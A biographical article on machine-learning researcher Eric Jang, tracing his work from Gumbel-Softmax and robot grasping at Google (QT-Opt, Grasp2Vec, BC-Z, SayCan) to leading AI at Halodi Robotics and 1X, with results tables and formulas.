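# Eric Jang: a professional biography, from Brown University and Google to 1X Technologies

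## From Brown University to robot grasping at Google, 2012 to 2018

Eric Jang is an American machine-learning researcher who has spent most of his career on robots. He studied at Brown University from 2012 to 2016, did research at Google from 2016 to 2022, and then led AI at the humanoid robot company Halodi Robotics, later renamed 1X Technologies, until January 2026. Since then he has worked independently.

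At Brown he earned a bachelor's degree (ScB) in applied mathematics and computer science and, concurrently, a master's (ScM) in computer science. He had arrived planning to study neuroscience, thinking he could teach himself computer science. He later called this a big mistake, partly because recruiters passed over a résumé with neuroscience on it. Laboratory work had also put him off. As a volunteer at the University of California, San Francisco, he spent most of his time pipetting, and he concluded that research in software was faster to repeat. Andrew Ng's online course drew him to machine learning in 2012. He still volunteered at a Stanford lab for brain-like computer hardware and simulated tadpole neurons at Brown, but it was hard to get such simulations to learn even simple tasks. Artificial neural networks were starting to work much better with a fraction of the computation, so he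 switched to them. In 2015 he watched a talk by the roboticist Sergey Levine on training robot controllers and decided he wanted to do that work. Levine co-authored all the grasping papers described below.

None of Jang's three summer internships was in robotics. In *internship experiences* (2015), a post on his website, he described ten weeks in the Pixar Undergraduate Program in 2013, a summer at Google writing features for the iOS version of Play Books, and the summer of 2015 at the hedge fund Two Sigma, where he worked on a portfolio-optimization project. He had wanted more mathematics in his work so that he would not be pigeonholed as a software engineer. He was wary of returning to Google, though its more open-ended research positions interested him.

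Google hired Jang as a software engineer in 2016. He had no doctorate and moved into research by doing it. He has credited the job partly to the internship post, which recruiters liked, and partly to a side project that grew out of his neuroscience work. He built the project even though a machine-learning professor at Brown had thought it was a terrible idea.

Some accounts name Jang's employer as Google Brain and others as Robotics at Google, and both are right for different years. On his papers from 2016 to 2018, Jang listed his affiliation as Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. In *Lessons from AI Research Projects* (2019), a look back at his first three years, he wrote that "Google Brain robotics" had since become "Robotics @ Google". The team is now part of Google DeepMind.

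### How a robot learns to grasp

A robot used for grasping research might have one arm with a two-finger gripper above a bin of household objects, and an over-the-shoulder camera. Several times during each attempt to grasp an object, software turns the latest picture into a small movement of the gripper. The function that does this, usually a neural network, is called the policy. A policy that works only on the objects it was trained on has little use in a kitchen, so researchers test it on objects held out of training. Good performance on these is called generalization, a term that also covers unfamiliar instructions and situations.

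The two main ways to train a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a person records demonstrations, for example by steering the arm to a cup and closing the gripper, and the network learns to copy the recorded movements. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes attempts, each attempt earns a reward (1 for a successful grasp, 0 for a failure), and training shifts the policy towards movements that lead to reward. Jang's grasping work of 2017 and 2018 relied on trial and error, while his later BC-Z project used imitation. Trial and error suits grasping because sensors can detect whether the gripper is holding something, so the arms can run overnight with nobody there to score the attempts.

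Google already had a system of this kind when Jang arrived. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, using 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. They trained a network to predict, from the camera image and a proposed movement, how likely the movement was to produce a successful grasp. The robot made the movement rated most likely to succeed, then used a new camera image to correct itself.

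### Gumbel-Softmax

Jang's first published paper, *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), addressed a problem in training neural networks and did not involve robots. He traced the paper to a water-cooler conversation with Shane (Shixiang) Gu, a Google Brain intern from the University of Cambridge.

Training a neural network relies on gradients. For every adjustable number in the network, the software calculates how much the error would change if that number moved slightly, then moves it in the direction that lowers the error. The calculation goes backwards from the output, layer by layer (hence "backpropagation"), so every layer has to respond smoothly to small changes. Many things one might want inside a network do not vary smoothly. Jang's examples in his blog post *Tutorial* (2016) include the notes on a keyboard and object classes such as "kitten"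 and "truck".

Suppose one layer computes probabilities for three classes and then draws one class at random. With the random numbers held fixed, a tiny rise in one probability almost always leaves the draw unchanged, so the derivative is zero. It is undefined at the exact points where the draw switches to another class. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) makes the same point about the argmax, the operation that picks the largest entry in a list. The layers before the choice therefore get no usable signal for training. An older workaround, the score function estimator, makes draws that turned out well more probable. Its gradient estimates are correct on average but very noisy, which slows training.

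Gu had introduced Jang to the Gumbel-Max trick, which separates the randomness from the probabilities. For each class $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, draw a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and compute the "Gumbel noise" $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. Then pick the class with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$. Over many draws, each class wins with exactly its own probability. The noise now comes in from outside, which solves half the problem, but picking the largest is still a jump. Jang and his co-authors replaced it with the softmax, a smooth function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1:

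$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how close the result is to choosing a single class. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the noise values are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2, the scores $\log \pi_i + g_i$ are about −0.59, −0.30 and −1.81. Gumbel-Max would pick the second class, even though the first had a higher probability. At temperature 1 the formula gives about 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11. At temperature 0.1 it gives about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00, and at temperature 10 all three numbers are close to a third.

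All of these values change smoothly with the probabilities, so a gradient exists. At low temperature the samples look like real choices, but the gradients vary wildly. Raising the temperature steadies the gradients, but the network then trains on blends that won't occur in use. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, stopping short of zero (at 0.5 in one experiment). For problems that need a real choice at every step, they offered a "straight-through" version, which uses the discrete choice in the forward pass and the smooth formula's gradient in the backward pass.

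They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. In one task the network predicted the bottom half of a digit from the top half, and in the other it compressed whole digits into a short code and redrew them. With a code made of twenty choices, each among ten options, the losses were 59.0 and 101.5, against 61.1 and 107.0 for the best competing method on each task (lower is better). With yes-or-no choices, the loss on the first task was only slightly lower than the best competitor's, at 58.5 against 58.7. The networks were small, and the comparison left out VIMCO, a strong method that uses several samples at once. Maddison and colleagues did compare their version with VIMCO, with mixed results.

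That version came from Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh at DeepMind in London, who had arrived at the same distribution independently and called it the Concrete distribution, from "continuous" and "discrete". According to Jang's *Tutorial*, the two groups found out about each other just as they were submitting to conferences, and he asked readers to cite both papers. He also wrote that, for his own paper, Gu supplied the framework for comparing the method with competing methods. Ben Poole, an intern from Stanford, did the appendix mathematics and the work on learning from partly labelled data, where the new method avoids a separate calculation for every possible class.

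In April 2017 Jang and Maddison built the distributions into TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) describes the estimator as widely used, and the University of Amsterdam's deep-learning course covers it in *SGA*, part of the UvA DL Notebooks. Jang explained the uptake by saying that "the simplest method to implement is the one that gets cited the most", and the core of the estimator takes 12 lines of Python.

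### Asking for a particular object

Levine's system grasped whatever was easiest to grasp. In Jang's first robotics project, a person named one of 16 kinds of object, such as a stapler or a spoon, and the robot had to pick an object of that kind from a cluttered bin. Jang was the first author of the paper, and his co-authors were Sudheendra Vijayanarasimhan, Peter Pastor, Julian Ibarz and Levine.

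In *End-to-End Learning of Semantic Grasping* (2017), Jang, Vijayanarasimhan and colleagues divided the task of grasping an object of a requested class between two networks, an approach based on a hypothesis about human vision. One network estimated the probability that a proposed movement would grasp any object. The other estimated which class the object would belong to if the grasp succeeded. Multiplying the two probabilities gave the chance of grasping an object of the requested class, and the robot made the movement with the highest chance.

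Eight KUKA industrial arms supplied about 2 million grasps for the first network, with success or failure recorded automatically. Class names were harder to get because people had to provide them. The team programmed the arms to hold each grasped object up to the camera, and paid online workers to label 20,000 of the close-ups. A classifier trained on those images then labelled 300,000 more. The team applied each label to the earlier, cluttered pictures from the same grasp, where the object was much harder to recognise.

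For the test, six robots each worked through bins of five objects from different classes. The figures are percentages of grasp attempts.

| System | Any object (unfamiliar objects) | Right class (training objects) | Right class (unfamiliar objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping network alone | 73.1 | 15.3 | 12.6 |
| Separate object detector, then grasp | 59.7 | 22.4 | 19.3 |
| One combined network | 24.3 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
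| Two streams, with extra grasping data | 63.0 | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus close-ups of the test objects | 61.7 | 46.0 | 39.0 |

The two-stream design clearly beat the alternatives but was far from useful. The fairest figure for new objects is 35.4%, because the system in the last row had trained on pictures of the test objects. Looking back in 2019, Jang thought the set-up itself was at fault. He called the notion of a class label "meaningless" and the wrong way to tell a robot what to fetch. He still valued the labelling trick as an example of robotics helping machine learning.

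### QT-Opt

The next project stopped using object names and aimed to make grasping more reliable. Levine's method scored each movement as if the gripper would go straight from there to the final grasp, so it could not account for the value of a preparatory push. Reinforcement learning can, using a Q-function, which estimates the total reward to come if the robot makes a certain movement now and the best available movements afterwards. Training moves the estimate for each step towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next step, so the reward for a successful grasp also raises the estimate for the push that made it possible.

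Several algorithms can train such a function, and trying them all on real arms would have been slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Quillen, Jang and colleagues, 2018) compared six methods in simulation, using 900 random shapes for training and 100 others for testing. Deirdre Quillen, Jang and Ofir Nachum contributed equally to the paper. Success rates on the new shapes reached about 90%. Simple methods performed surprisingly well compared with popular ones, and Q-learning did well when data was scarce. A year later, Jang said that Q-learning "works and scales pretty well".

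*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan et al., 2018) then applied Q-learning to real robots. Jang was sixth of its eleven authors. The main technical obstacle was that a gripper can move in infinitely many ways, so it is impossible to compare every movement and pick the best. Other researchers had trained a second network to propose movements, which tends to make training unstable. QT-Opt instead samples 64 candidate movements, keeps the 6 with the highest Q-values, fits a bell curve to them, draws 64 more from that curve and repeats the selection.

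Seven robot arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, using roughly 1,000 different objects. A crude scripted routine that succeeded 15 to 30% of the time collected the first data, and the learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50%. In the main test, each arm made 102 attempts on objects not used in training. After a last round of training with 28,000 new attempts, 96% of grasps succeeded, compared with 87% without that round. Levine's earlier method succeeded 78% of the time when trained on its own 900,000 grasps, and 67% when trained on data adapted from the new set.

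Without being programmed to, the policy also knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip, separated blocks that were packed together, and followed a ball that rolled away. The 96% success rate, however, came from tests in which the robots could pick up any object and dropped it back in the bin afterwards. When one robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, its success rate was 76%, because the last few objects were small and often stuck in corners. The older method's rate was 72%. Kalashnikov and colleagues also acknowledged that the real-world comparisons were less tightly controlled because they had built up the data over a series of experiments.

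### Grasp2Vec

Once the robots could grasp dependably, Jang returned to having them fetch a particular object, this time without class names. He shared first authorship of the resulting paper with Coline Devin, an intern from the University of California, Berkeley. The other authors were Levine and Vincent Vanhoucke, who had earlier encouraged the Gumbel-Softmax work.

The idea is a subtraction. When a robot lifts an object out of a bin, the difference between the bin before and the bin after is that object. Jang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Grasp2Vec*, trained one network, $\phi_s$, to turn a picture of the bin into a list of numbers, and another, $\phi_o$, to do the same for a picture of the object in the gripper, so that

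$$\phi_s(\text{before}) - \phi_s(\text{after}) \approx \phi_o(\text{object})$$

Giving every picture the same numbers would satisfy this requirement but be useless, so the training objective also pushes each difference away from the other objects in the same batch. No person labels anything, and every successful grasp adds an example. The user asks for an object by showing a picture of it.

Six or seven robot arms made 437,000 successful grasps of about 500 objects. Using only the subtraction, the system found a matching picture of the removed object 88% of the time for objects it had not trained on, compared with 22% for a standard image-recognition network in a comparable test. It could also locate a requested object in a crowded bin, with 81% accuracy on new objects, although it had never been given the locations of any objects.

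The team used this both in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, the similarity between the requested object and the grasped one served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The trained policy fetched the right object 80.1% of the time for familiar objects and 53.9% for new ones. A policy trained on perfect labels scored 83.9% and 43.7%, so the similarity reward worked nearly as well on familiar objects and better on new ones. The real robots had no such training. The system located the requested object, moved the gripper above it and then used an ordinary policy for grasping any object. If the grasped object looked wrong, the system dropped it and tried again. It succeeded 80.8% of the time with training objects and 62.9% with new ones. The task differs somewhat from the 2017 one, which specified a class instead of a particular object, so these results are not directly comparable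 with the earlier 35.4%, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The system still confused similar objects, such as two mugs or several white objects.

Jang drew much the same lesson from all of these projects. In *Lessons from AI Research Projects*, he wrote that the biggest gains come from high-quality data, which many researchers neglect because their benchmarks come with data. He also learned from QT-Opt that most people were excited about what it could do and did not care how he and his colleagues had trained it. His main complaint was that robotics research was slow. Most deep-learning papers took two or three months, but a robotics project took about one person-year because the team had to collect its own data, build the software to process it and run every test on a physical machine. He and his colleagues wrote a shared software framework, Tensor2Robot,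 which he called "just the beginning", to cut some of that work.

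## Robots that follow spoken and written instructions, 2018 to 2022

From 2018 to 2021 Jang worked on BC-Z, a project that used imitation learning instead of trial and error. QT-Opt had taken four months to learn grasping by trial and error, a skill that sensors could score. No sensor detects whether a tray is clean or a bottle is upright, so a person usually has to score attempts at such tasks. For BC-Z, people demonstrated 100 tasks, and one network learned to copy them all. The researchers then gave it instructions for tasks that nobody had demonstrated.

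Jang's reason for switching to imitation learning, which he gave in his essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (October 2021), was that it makes better use of large amounts of data. In imitation learning, every recorded camera image is paired with the movement the person made next, so every image can be used to correct the network. In reinforcement learning, the software has to run the policy to find out how good it is, which can take thousands of attempts for one task, and then estimate which movements made the difference. Each extra task adds to that work. Q-learning, the method behind QT-Opt, can reuse old recordings, but its training targets come from the network's own estimates, which makes training unstable. Jang expected this problem to grow with larger models and more varied tasks. His colleagues had tried newer methods of this kind on large robotics problems and found them harder to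 get working than imitation. Jang called his estimate of the extra work "hand-wavy". He published the essay after BC-Z had worked, so it may be tidier than his original reasoning.

He also argued for learning over the hand-written programs that many roboticists still preferred. In *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), a talk at Brown, he used the example of spreading jam on toast. A programmer might divide the job into scooping, depositing and spreading, but would then need rules for an unplugged toaster, an almost empty jar and the end slice of the loaf. Jang thought that it was "utterly hopeless" to write down every such case, and that a network could learn them from recordings instead. He conceded that classical methods still did better on some tasks.

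### BC-Z

Jang and Alex Irpan contributed equally to the paper *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022). "BC" stands for behavioural cloning, another name for imitation learning. Their co-authors were Mohi Khansari and Daniel Kappler of Everyday Robots, a sister company of Google; Frederik Ebert, an intern from Berkeley; Corey Lynch; and Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, who supervised. Jang, Irpan and Ebert ran the experiments on different kinds of instruction.

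Each robot had one arm, a two-finger gripper and a camera in its head, and stood at a table with 6 to 15 household objects. The team collected demonstrations by teleoperation. An operator stood behind the robot holding two virtual-reality controllers, and the arm followed the operator's hand, updating ten times a second. The researchers drew the tasks at random because operators who chose their own picked tasks that the scene made easy. A network trained on data from self-chosen tasks could learn to infer the task from the camera image and ignore the instruction. This first phase produced 11,108 complete demonstrations.

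When a policy trained only to copy demonstrations makes a small error, the arm ends up somewhere that no demonstration covers, and the next error is likely to be larger. To collect examples of recovery, Jang and colleagues used human-gated DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). A person watched the current policy attempt a task and, if it was about to fail, held down a switch to take over the arm, fixed the problem and let go. The team added the corrections to the training data, trained a new policy and repeated the process. Sixteen rounds added 14,769 demonstrations, for a total of 25,877, or 125 hours of robot time across 12 robots. On eight tasks, policies trained only on complete demonstrations succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 47% for policies trained on the same amount of data split evenly between complete demonstrations and corrections. Policies that needed fewer interventions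 also tended to succeed more often, so the team could track progress without separate tests.

A language network already trained on ordinary text converted each instruction into a list of 512 numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The team left this network unchanged. The policy used the numbers to scale and shift the intermediate results of its image processing (a technique called FiLM), so the same picture could lead to different movements depending on the instruction. In training, the robot had handled grapes and had put other things in the ceramic bowl, but the grapes and the bowl had never appeared together. The team hoped that "place grapes in ceramic bowl" would still produce numbers the policy could use.

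A video of a person doing the task could replace the sentence. The team recorded 18,726 of these videos and trained a second network to convert them into the same kind of list of numbers. At first, the network grouped the videos by the objects in view rather than by the person's actions. The researchers then trained it to also match the list for the corresponding sentence, which helped.

At each step the policy predicted the next ten movements. The robot made only the first, took a new picture and predicted again. Predicting the other nine gave the network more to learn from and let the researchers see where the policy was heading. At ten steps a second, each demonstrated movement is tiny, and a network that copied them exactly made the robot move too slowly and hesitantly. The team instead trained it to aim for a position several steps ahead, with a shorter lead when the gripper was opening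 or closing. On one task this raised success from 3% to 45%.

The table gives average success rates with four or five distracting objects on the table for the new tasks.

| How the robot received the task | 21 of the training tasks | 28 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A code for each task | 42% | not applicable |
| A sentence | 40% | 32% |
| A video of a person | 24% | 4% |

With a single distracting object, the robot succeeded in 38% of attempts on average across all 28 new tasks. The abstract gives a higher figure, 44% on 24 tasks, because it leaves out the four on which the robot never succeeded. With four or five distracting objects, the robot succeeded at least once on 20 of the 28. The margins of error correspond to only about 10 or 20 attempts at most tasks, so the figures for single tasks are rough. They range from 82% for putting a sponge in a tray to 0% for putting a metal cup in a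 red bowl. Wiping a tray with a sponge worked 40% of the time with one distracting object and never with four or five.

Most failures happened in the last centimetre, when the gripper didn't close, didn't let go, or dropped the object just beside its target. The arm usually went to the right object, and on the training tasks the robot did almost as well with sentences as with codes, so the weak point was probably control, not language. In *Can Robots Follow Instructions for New Tasks?*, Finn and Jang (2022) noted the small gap in performance between old and new tasks and concluded that better control alone could considerably improve the results.

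The tasks were new only in that they recombined familiar objects and actions, and the commands had a fixed verb-and-noun form. Within those limits, training on many tasks clearly helped. A network trained only on the 1,000 demonstrations of putting a bottle in a ceramic bowl succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 52% for the network trained on all the data.

The team also trained robots to push open meeting-room doors, using 12,000 real demonstrations and 36,000 simulated ones. To make the simulated images look real, they used RetinaGAN, a network Jang had developed with Daniel Ho, Kanishka Rao and others. The robots succeeded 87% of the time on the 24 doors used in training and 94% of the time on four others.

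Jang admitted in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) that he had started the project "ideologically opposed" to simulation, but he finished it with the opposite view. He changed his mind because testing on real robots took too many attempts. If a robot succeeds about half the time, it takes 5,000 attempts to measure the rate to within a little over one percentage point, and a general-purpose robot has thousands of tasks. He now wanted to do much of the testing in software, either in simulators or with world models, which predict what a robot will see next from what it has seen and what it does.

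### BC-Z and today's robot models

When he left 1X in 2026, Jang wrote that BC-Z "pioneered a lot of the standard ingredients" of today's vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot actions. He listed five: generalization to unseen commands, human-guided DAgger, predicting several actions at once, "manipulation keypoints", and a small image network (ResNet-18) with FiLM. The BC-Z paper supports only part of his account.

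Jang's case is strongest on unseen commands. He and his colleagues tested the system seriously, on real robots with 28 new tasks, and Finn and Jang described the result as one of the first signs that robots could carry out behaviours that were not in their training data. But Jang and his colleagues wrote at the time that others had already explored the system's main properties, and that they wanted to see whether the ideas would scale. They took human-guided DAgger from research on self-driving cars and showed that it could double success rates in manipulation. ResNet-18 and FiLM were also existing tools, and many current vision-language-action models use a large pretrained vision-language model instead.

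Predicting several actions at once is now usually called "action chunking". In its common form, the robot carries out several of the predicted movements before predicting again, but BC-Z's robots carried out only one. An experiment that stopped the other nine predictions from influencing the rest of the network was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much they helped. The paper describes no keypoints. The closest equivalent was a spatial softmax, a layer that reduces an image to the coordinates of a few points, and performance improved when the team removed it. Jang may have been thinking of other work from those years. The paper supports the claim that BC-Z combined existing techniques and showed that they worked together on real robots, but not that it pioneered them.

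### "Just ask for generalization"

In his October 2021 essay, Jang defended imitation and proposed that the same kind of training could take over the main job of reinforcement learning, which is to find behaviour better than what is in the data.

Suppose researchers have 10,000 recordings of a robot wiping up spills. The worst removed 20% of the spill and the best removed 90%. A network trained to copy all of them will wipe about as well as the average recording. The researchers could instead label each recording with its result, and train the network to predict the next movement from the picture and the label. The network then learns both bad and good wiping, and which labels go with each. To get good wiping, the researchers set the label to 90. *Decision Transformer*, one of Jang's examples, uses the total reward still to come as the label. A label can also be a sentence describing the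 goal or style of a recording, which people can add afterwards.

With the label set to 90, the network only has to imitate the best recordings. No recording earned a label of 100, so the data doesn't show what perfect wiping looks like, and the network may repeat its 90% behaviour or do something arbitrary. Jang's best evidence that models can go beyond their data was a method called D-REX. It adds random noise to a mediocre policy, assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse, and trains a model to rank the results. The ranking then extends to behaviour better than the original policy's. But D-REX only learns to score behaviour this way, and still uses reinforcement learning to find the better behaviour.

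Jang had raised a similar doubt a month earlier. In *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, he wrote that a value function (an estimate of future reward) for a policy that succeeds 70% of the time can be used to judge whether a new policy is nearer 70% or 30%, but cannot reliably be used to identify one that reaches 95%. BC-Z doesn't settle the matter, because doing new tasks is different from doing the demonstrated tasks better. When the team trained the system to empty bins, it picked 3.4 objects a minute, compared with 6.3 for the human operators.

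In answers printed below the essay, Jang conceded that a little search (trying out options before choosing) can help a great deal, but said that learning should take over where search becomes too hard. He also suggested using the same method to get AI systems to do what people intend, by labelling a model's past behaviour according to how well it matched various intentions and then asking the model for the one wanted. He acknowledged that this "sounds flippant" but thought such simple ideas deserved more serious attention.

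The essay left open how far a model can generalize, or in Jang's words, how much is "too much to ask for". It was unclear, for example, how many homes a robot would need to train in before it could wash dishes in any home. *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (December 2021) took up the question but gave no number. In it, Jang suggested that generalization has the same structure as language. Anyone who understands "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" also understands "Bob ran home", and a robot that recombines objects and actions is doing something similar. Language models learn such patterns from text, which is far cheaper to collect than robot data. He therefore proposed to "bolt" generalization onto other systems by using a large language model, with small networks to convert images into its inputs and its outputs into, for example, movements.

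He cited BC-Z as evidence. The team had struggled for years to get new tasks working from videos, and succeeded only after matching the videos to sentences. That partly supports the idea, but the success rate on new tasks shown by video was still only 4%. The last-centimetre failures also suggest a limit, because a language model can connect "wipe" with "tray" but was little help in deciding when to close a gripper.

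### SayCan

BC-Z could respond to "place grapes in red bowl" but could not handle "I spilled my drink, can you help?" When researchers gave GPT-3 the second request, it suggested using a vacuum cleaner (Ichter and Hausman, 2022, *Towards Helpful Robots*). The robot had no vacuum cleaner and had not been trained to use one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, which restricts the language model to a fixed list of things the robot can do and checks each one against the scene in front of the robot.

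Every skill has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". The language model scores how likely each description is as the next step in answering the request. A value function estimates, from what the robot senses, how likely the skill is to succeed right now. The system multiplies the two and picks the largest result:

$$\text{next skill} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

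Here $i$ is the request together with the steps already taken, $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ is the current situation, and $c_\pi$ means that the skill succeeds. With made-up numbers, and no sponge in view, the choice after "I spilled my drink" might look like this:

| Skill | Useful (language model) | Feasible (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
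| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Pick up the can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Using the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Finding a sponge has a higher product of the two scores, so the robot does that first. The system then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every option again. With a sponge now in view, picking it up is feasible and has the highest product. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

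The system used both training methods Jang had worked with. The policy for picking things up was trained by imitation, following BC-Z, and its value function was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, using a successor to QT-Opt. Finding objects and putting them down were simpler. The system already knew where the objects were, so it carried out "find a sponge" by driving to a stored position, and it used a conventional motion planner to put things down.

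Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 requests. Three people assessed each plan and each attempt, and at least two had to agree that it was right.

| System | Correct plan | Request carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with FLAN, a smaller language model | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM choosing skills without value functions | 67% | not tested |
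| PaLM writing freely, matched to the nearest skills | 74% | not tested |
| Imitation policy given the whole request | not applicable | 0% |

Adding value functions cut planning errors from 33% to 16%, though the advantage over letting PaLM write freely was smaller. The robot also did better with PaLM than with FLAN, so a better language model could improve a robot with no new robot data, much as Jang had hoped in his December essay. The robot finished only 47% of the longest requests. It often failed because the language model stopped too early, for instance after fetching one of two objects. Requests with a negation, such as one for a snack that isn't an apple, also caused problems until the team had the model write a short explanation before choosing. In a separate test with drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them. SayCan also had no easy way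 to respond when a skill failed despite a high score.

In *Making robots more helpful with language*, Google described the PaLM version as the first system to use a large language model to plan for a real robot, and said people could give it requests by text or speech.

The paper has 45 authors, listed alphabetically. According to its list of contributions, Brian Ichter initiated and led the SayCan algorithm, which Karol Hausman, Levine and Alexander Toshev helped develop. Fei Xia led the work of running it on robots, and Hausman and Rao co-led the project. Jang's listed contributions, separate from the algorithm, were helping to set the research and team direction, managing the training data, developing the imitation policies and writing parts of the paper. On his website, Jang says he co-led the Brain Moonshot team, a group of more than 20 full-time staff that produced SayCan, and worked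 on aligning incentives within it.

The policies trained on 68,000 teleoperated demonstrations, collected on ten robots over 11 months, plus 12,000 successes filtered from 276,000 attempts that the robots made on their own. In his Brown talk, Jang had described finding a recording in which the robot did nothing for five minutes, probably because the operator had forgotten to stop it, and warned that such noise can ruin training. He had also explained that changes to the robot's control software can make older demonstrations misleading, because the same command no longer produces the same movement.

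Newer systems don't rely on a fixed list of skills as SayCan did. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) convert images and instructions directly into movements. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (September 2026), Jang wrote that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were starting to do robotic tasks "quite competently" without robot-specific training.

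## Leading AI at Halodi Robotics and 1X, 2022 to January 2026

When Jang left Google in 2022, he took about two weeks to decide where to go next. His essay *All Roads Lead to Rome* (April 2022) lists the pros and cons of his options. A large technology company would have paid him in the low seven figures and given him enormous computing power, but less freedom. OpenAI was ahead in language models, but its culture and leadership already seemed settled. He also considered Tesla, language-model start-ups, healthcare, cryptocurrency and a company of his own.

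He had expected to start that company, which would have built tools for managing and labelling training data. Then he talked to potential customers and couldn't get excited about their problems, such as ranking posts in a feed. He also feared that chief executives never return to technical work. He was tempted to work on generative models because they generalized more impressively than anything in robotics. But the field was crowded, and he thought it would probably develop the same way without him.

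Jang based his decision on whether a company had a technical lead over its competitors. He estimated that Halodi Robotics, a Norwegian maker of humanoid robots, was about five years ahead in hardware, and that OpenAI was about one year ahead in language models. These were guesses, and he expected his table of them to look wrong later.

The essay's title comes from Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had told Jang that every successful technology company would become an AGI company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can do everything a person can. Jang argued that each further improvement to a product needs much harder technology than the last. Driving on motorways is fairly easy, but driving on every residential street may take something close to general intelligence. In his view, companies would reach AGI using data that only they had. Alphabet had people's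 searches, and Halodi would have recordings from a robot that could go wherever people go and handle what they handle. Jang planned to deliver something useful to customers within a year, and to solve manipulation in five years and AGI in twenty.

The argument is a reason for companies to want better AI, but not for each to build its own. Jang partly retreated in March 2024, when he wrote that start-ups training large models from scratch had paid heavily for something others now got for free. He expected most successful start-ups to build on openly released models instead.

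### From Halodi to 1X

Chief executive Bernt Børnich and three others founded Halodi in Moss, Norway, in 2014. Its robot EVE had a human-like upper body on wheels. Halodi agreed in March 2022 to supply 140 EVEs to the American security firm ADT, according to the company profile *1X* (Segal, 2025).

Halodi had about 40 people in Norway and two in Texas when Jang joined as vice president of AI, and he was its only employee in California. He and his first hire worked from his garage for a few months to save money. He later recruited the AI team, set up the California office and introduced the company to Bay Area investors.

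In March 2023 Halodi became 1X Technologies and raised $23.5 million in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund. It raised another $100 million in January 2024. Segal describes hiring Jang as part of a turning point, when the company began to combine its hardware with modern AI. Jang hasn't named the investors he introduced, so his part in the OpenAI deal is unclear. Around the time of the deal, 1X turned from pilot projects with businesses towards robots for the home.

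### Operators who train their own models

At 1X, operators both recorded demonstrations and trained the policies, whereas at Google researchers had done the training. 1X described the system, which used demonstrations from 30 EVEs, in early 2024. The AI team first trained a base model on tasks ranging from tidying to opening doors. Further training narrowed it to one family of skills, such as opening doors, and then to a single task, such as opening a particular door. The last step took a few minutes of new demonstrations and a desktop computer. The finished network took in camera images and sent commands to the wheels, torso, head, arms and grippers ten times a second.

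Jang thought 1X was the first robotics company to have its data collectors train the robots. He wrote that this let operators quickly learn whether their demonstrations were good and how many they needed. It also meant that the number of skills no longer depended on how fast engineers could write code.

1X used the system for security patrols in 2023, and Jang lists deploying EVEs at customer sites among his contributions. The product combined autonomy with remote control, which let one person operate a fleet of EVEs. A video released with the 2024 description had no teleoperation or cuts, but 1X gave no success rates, so it is unclear how often the robots failed.

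The next problem was to join short skills together. Each skill has to start from wherever the last one left the robot, and a robot that succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time completes all five only 59% of the time. According to The Robot Report's *1X adds talent from BMW, Tesla to strengthen leadership team* (2024), 1X trained separate models for different skills and had people trigger them in sequence by voice. Jang said that useful home robots "have to chain tasks together smoothly". The company still wanted a single model for everything. To test new models, it compared their predictions with a baseline, a method it called "shadow mode".

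### Predicting whether a policy will succeed

Since 2021, Jang had wanted to move much of robot testing into software. At 1X, one round of training could produce dozens of versions of a policy, too many to measure properly on real robots. How closely a policy copied its demonstrations was a poor predictor of how well it would work.

In June 2025, 1X published a technical report on a world model for this purpose. The model takes a few camera frames and the exact movements a policy proposes, then generates a four-second video of what would happen and a score for how well the task is going. 1X trained it on web video for general knowledge of the world, and on recordings of the robots EVE and NEO, 1X's newer humanoid with legs. The team labeled the last frame of each recording +1 for success or −1 for failure, and gave earlier frames values closer to zero the further they were from the end.

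On one task, EVE had to move an object between sections of a shelf. When trained on recordings of that task, the world model correctly predicted success or failure 63.06% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 71.17% when the team added a much larger set of recordings from another task.

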